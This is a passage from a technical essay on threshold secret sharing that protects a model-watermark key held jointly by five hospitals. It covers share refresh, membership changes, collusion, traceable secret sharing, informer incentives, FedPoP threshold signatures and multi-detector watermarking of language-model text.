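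The method has two thresholds. Groups above the upper one can recover the secret, and groups below the lower one learn practically nothing, but there is no guarantee for groups in between. For a 61-bit key entry at the usual security level, the gap between the thresholds has to be about 190 bits. For five equal hospitals to get the effect of t = 3, each would need a remainder at least that long, or about 24 bytes per entry instead of the 8 bytes of a Shamir share. Handing out extra Shamir shares is therefore the better way to weight the hospitals, unless one deserves many times the weight of another.

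### Refreshing the shares

A thief who breaks into one hospital a year will have three shares after three years. In 1991, Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed a defence now called proactive secret sharing. The parties regularly replace all their shares with new ones for the same secret, so a thief has to steal t shares between two replacements.

Each hospital draws a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero and sends every other hospital the polynomial's value at that hospital's point. Each hospital then adds the values it receives, along with its own polynomial's value at its own point, to its old share. Since the added polynomials are all zero at x = 0, the secret stays the same. Suppose the five polynomials for the first key entry add up to 40x + 13x², again modulo 97.

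| Hospital | Old share | Value added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 53 | 80 |
| 2 | 59 | 35 | 94 |
| 3 | 4 | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | 56 | 77 | 36 |
| 5 | 21 | 40 | 61 |

Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 now get 3 × 80 − 3 × 94 + 47 = 5, the correct key entry. A thief who stole the shares of hospitals 1 and 2 before the refresh and hospital 3's share after it gets 3 × 27 − 3 × 59 + 47 = −49, or 48 modulo 97, which is unrelated to the key.

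If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given share in a year, the chance of getting three of the five within ten years is about 0.0075 without refreshes and about 0.0001 with a refresh every year. The second figure assumes that the hospitals find and remove the thief before each refresh, because a thief who is still in a hospital's system during the refresh gets the new share as well.

A refresh takes as much traffic as creating the key without a dealer. During training, the hospitals should refresh their shares between rounds, because old and new shares used in the same round would not add up to the key. A hospital could cheat by sending values of a polynomial that is not zero at x = 0, which would change the key. Pedersen's commitments can rule this out. The original commitment to the key remains valid after an honest refresh, which does not change the key.

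Refreshing the shares complicates disputes over earlier checks. The partial results on file lie on the old polynomial, so a hospital that reruns a check with its new share will appear to contradict them, even though the total is the same. To settle a dispute, the hospitals have to repeat the whole check with new shares and compare only the totals.

### Why old shares must be destroyed

Three old shares still reveal the key, no matter how often the hospitals have refreshed them since. The refresh helps only if hospitals delete their old shares, including those in backups. Only three of the five need to do this, because at most two old shares then remain. A hospital can make deletion easier by encrypting each share under a short key kept in a secure device, because destroying the short key makes every backup unreadable.

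Hospitals that created the key without a dealer also still remember their own contributions to it, which a refresh does not change.

### Recovering a share and changing the members

If hospital 2 loses its share, any three others can restore it without rebuilding the key. The Lagrange formula can calculate the curve at any point, not only at zero. For hospitals 1, 3 and 4, the coefficients for the value at x = 2 are 1/3, 1 and −1/3. Multiplying the original shares by these coefficients gives 9, 4 and 46 modulo 97, which add up to 59, the lost share. The three hospitals must hide the separate values with random numbers that cancel in the sum, as in secure aggregation. Otherwise hospital 2 could divide each value by its public coefficient and learn everyone's share.

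A new member can get a share in the same way. For a sixth hospital, hospitals 1, 2 and 3 use the coefficients 6, −15 and 10, which give 93, the value of the curve at x = 6. The threshold remains three, which is now only half the group.

Removing a member is harder because nobody can make it forget its share. If hospital 5 leaves, the others can refresh their shares without it, and its old share won't work with the new ones. But if two of the remaining hospitals have kept their old shares, they can still combine them with hospital 5's to recover the key.

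The same problem arises if the group raises the threshold from three to four, because any three surviving old shares would still reconstruct the key. In the usual method, three hospitals convert their Shamir shares into additive ones, and each divides its additive share among the new group with a polynomial of the new degree. Each recipient adds up the pieces to get its new share. This can move the key to a different number of members with a different threshold, or to an entirely new set of organisations, without anyone seeing the key.

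Bakr and colleagues assume a fixed set of clients, so they do not test such changes.

### When t parties collude

Three hospitals that trust one another can pool their shares, rebuild the key and subtract the mark without the other two noticing. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) stress in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that the dealer cannot detect such collusion under Shamir's scheme, let alone prove it to a judge.

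The three hospitals can remove the mark without showing one another their shares. They run the embedding step among themselves with a negative strength, using secure aggregation and the coefficients for their own group. Any three hospitals would get the same result, so the cleaned model can't be used to identify which three produced it.

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, try to make the sale of shares traceable. They imagine a collector who advertises for shares and promises the sellers that nobody will be able to prove anything against them. Under Shamir's scheme the collector can keep this promise, because the dealer knows every share and an accused seller can say that the dealer produced the evidence. The paper defines a scheme with two further guarantees. If the collector's program reveals anything about the secret, a tracing procedure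 can identify at least one seller, with evidence a judge can check. A dealer also cannot incriminate an innocent party, even by conspiring with all the others.

Their construction assumes a secure way for two parties to compute jointly. It also requires a threshold of at least 4, so it would not cover the hospitals' t = 3. The investigators also need the collector's program and whatever the sellers handed over. Shares are long because their size grows with the square of the secret's length (Hoffmann, 2024). Ignoring constants, a 61-bit key entry would take 465 bytes instead of 8, or about 5 gigabytes per hospital for the whole key.

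*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) gave the first practical constructions. It considers a program that contains some leaked shares and returns the secret when someone supplies the missing ones. Investigators try to find out whose shares leaked, but they can only feed the program inputs and look at its outputs. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 sell the company a program containing their shares, and investigators enter hospital 3's share and then the same number plus 1. The output rises by hospital 3's Lagrange coefficient, which depends on whose shares are inside and so can help identify the hospitals that leaked them.

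| Shares inside the program | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | +1 |
| Hospitals 1 and 4 | −2 |
| Hospitals 1 and 5 | −5/4 (23 modulo 97) |
| Hospitals 2 and 4 | −8 |
| Hospitals 2 and 5 | −5 |
| Hospitals 4 and 5 | +10 |

A change of 1 therefore points to hospitals 1 and 2, but it would not prove their guilt, because any three hospitals can calculate the other two's shares and build a program that incriminates them.

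Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) observe that the earlier schemes assume valid shares and honest shareholders. Their *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* also covers dealers and shareholders who cheat. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extends tracing beyond simple thresholds, which would matter to a group with weighted shares. However, *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier questions.

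Tracing is aimed at sellers who hold fewer than t shares. Goyal and colleagues point out that it becomes meaningless once t parties pool their shares, because they can rebuild the secret without any collector. For encryption keys, *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026) describes a method that lets anyone examine a decryption program built by t or more members. Each member's key contains a hidden codeword. Investigators send the program encrypted messages in which they replace more and more parts with random data, and the point at which it starts to fail reveals a letter of a codeword. The method works only if members' keys leave a trace in whatever the members build from them. It can't trace a rebuilt watermark key, which is the same list of numbers for every coalition.

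### Rewards for informers

Another approach is to make colluders afraid of one another. In the scheme of Dziembowski and colleagues, the members leave a deposit, for instance in an automated contract on a blockchain. Rebuilding the secret early requires a very large number of hash calculations. A single computer can do these quickly, but computers doing them jointly while hiding their inputs from one another would take far too long. Someone therefore has to do the hashing alone, and the record of that work is evidence against another member, who then loses the deposit. Dziembowski and colleagues prove that every successful early reconstruction gives at least one participant such evidence, and that an honest member cannot be framed even if everybody else conspires. They assume that no single party controls t shares and that joint hashing stays slow.

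The scheme is for secrets that will eventually become public, such as sealed bids, votes and embargoed documents. Evidence is worthless after the agreed date. The hospitals, however, never want to publish their key. They also need to use their shares to run the test with little computation, which conflicts with the protection because any three hospitals could run the test on "models" with a single nonzero weight and learn the whole key, one entry at a time, without any hashing.

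Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, make no assumptions about how the parties collude. In their scheme, the first party to prove it knows something about the secret wins a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. The hospitals' published commitment would make such a proof easy, since an informer who knows the key can open the commitment. Each colluder has to fear that another will report first, so hospitals that care about money should not collude.

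With five hospitals and t = 3, this works if at most one hospital is malicious, meaning that it would collude even at a loss. If two are malicious, a third can join them, report first and collect the reward, while the two innocent hospitals pay penalties along with the guilty ones. Gong and colleagues show that no rule can prevent this under a plain threshold, because the members are interchangeable and a report does not identify who else took part.

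Their remedy is to let only certain groups use the key, chosen so that a few members of a group identify the rest. With seven parties, they use seven groups of three, arranged so that any two parties are together in exactly one group. Two informers then reveal the third colluder. But with five hospitals, only two groups of three can be formed without any pair appearing twice, for example hospitals 1, 2 and 3 and hospitals 1, 4 and 5. The two groups always have one hospital in common, and that hospital could block every check, so the five would lose most of the benefit of a threshold.

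None of these papers applies its method to the key of a model watermark. Penalties could still discourage hospitals from colluding, but they would have to exceed what the colluders could earn by selling an unmarked model.

### Signing the model instead

The hospitals could instead divide a signing key, as *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) does. This system for joint training leaves the weights alone and lets a participant prove its role in the training to a company that uses the model.

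1. After a round of training, every client signs the new model with its share of the signing key. The server combines at least t of these partial signatures into one.
2. The server gives all the clients that took part the signature and a second secret key, which is the same for each of them.
3. To prove its participation, a client sends the company a hash of the model. The company compares it with the hash of the model it is using.
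4. If the hashes match, the client sends the signature and shows that it knows the second key without revealing it.

The company learns that at least t clients signed the model, but it does not learn which client is talking to it and cannot link two proofs by the same client. A group of fewer than t dishonest clients cannot forge a signature.

İşler and colleagues tested the system on handwritten digits with up to 100 clients, on an ordinary processor. A proof took 0.061 seconds. They report that the system adds 0.97 seconds to each training round with 100 clients, 10% of them absent. In their detailed results, however, 0.97 seconds is the server's time for secure aggregation, which the group would need anyway. Signing took a client 0.20 seconds and combining the signatures took the server another 0.20, so the system probably adds about 0.4 seconds.

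Here the threshold applies only to creating the signature, which takes t clients. Afterwards any one of them can use it alone. The scheme puts no mark in the weights, so the model loses no accuracy and a thief has nothing to remove. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and the proof fails. The scheme also relies on the company to hash its own model honestly.

*FedPoP* therefore suits groups whose customers have no reason to hide where their model came from, such as when clients want a share of the licence fees or ask a company to delete their contribution. A thief would fine-tune the model slightly and then deny having taken it, so the hospitals need the watermark to catch theft, though they can use both methods. A dated, published threshold signature on the finished model would also serve as the record that lets a single hospital show which model came first.

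### Letting each detector check alone

A provider of a language model may want many outsiders, such as schools and newspapers, to recognise its text without assembling a coalition. The scheme in *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* gives each of them its own key. The provider generates a block of text, signs it so that only the chosen detectors can check the signature, and hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block. To hide each bit, the model generates candidate blocks until the hash of one matches the bit, which takes two attempts on average.

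Honest detectors always reach the same verdict, and none of them can forge a text that the others would accept. With a single shared key, any detector could forge one. But a detector cannot convince a judge that a text is marked, because the detectors themselves could have produced a text that looks marked to outsiders. In an optional version, the provider alone can prove that a text came from its model. The design suits routine screening, where each detector only has to convince itself. It does not help the hospitals, because it marks text rather than weights and they need evidence that persuades outsiders.

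Letting one party check texts alone also makes it easier to monitor people. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) argue in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that the signal that marks a text as machine-made can also link it to whoever generated it, and that insiders with access to a detector can exploit this. If a provider divided the detection key among five organisations with t = 3, no single employee or organisation could run such searches unnoticed. Every ordinary check would also need three organisations to respond, which is reasonable for a court case but probably not for a school marking essays.
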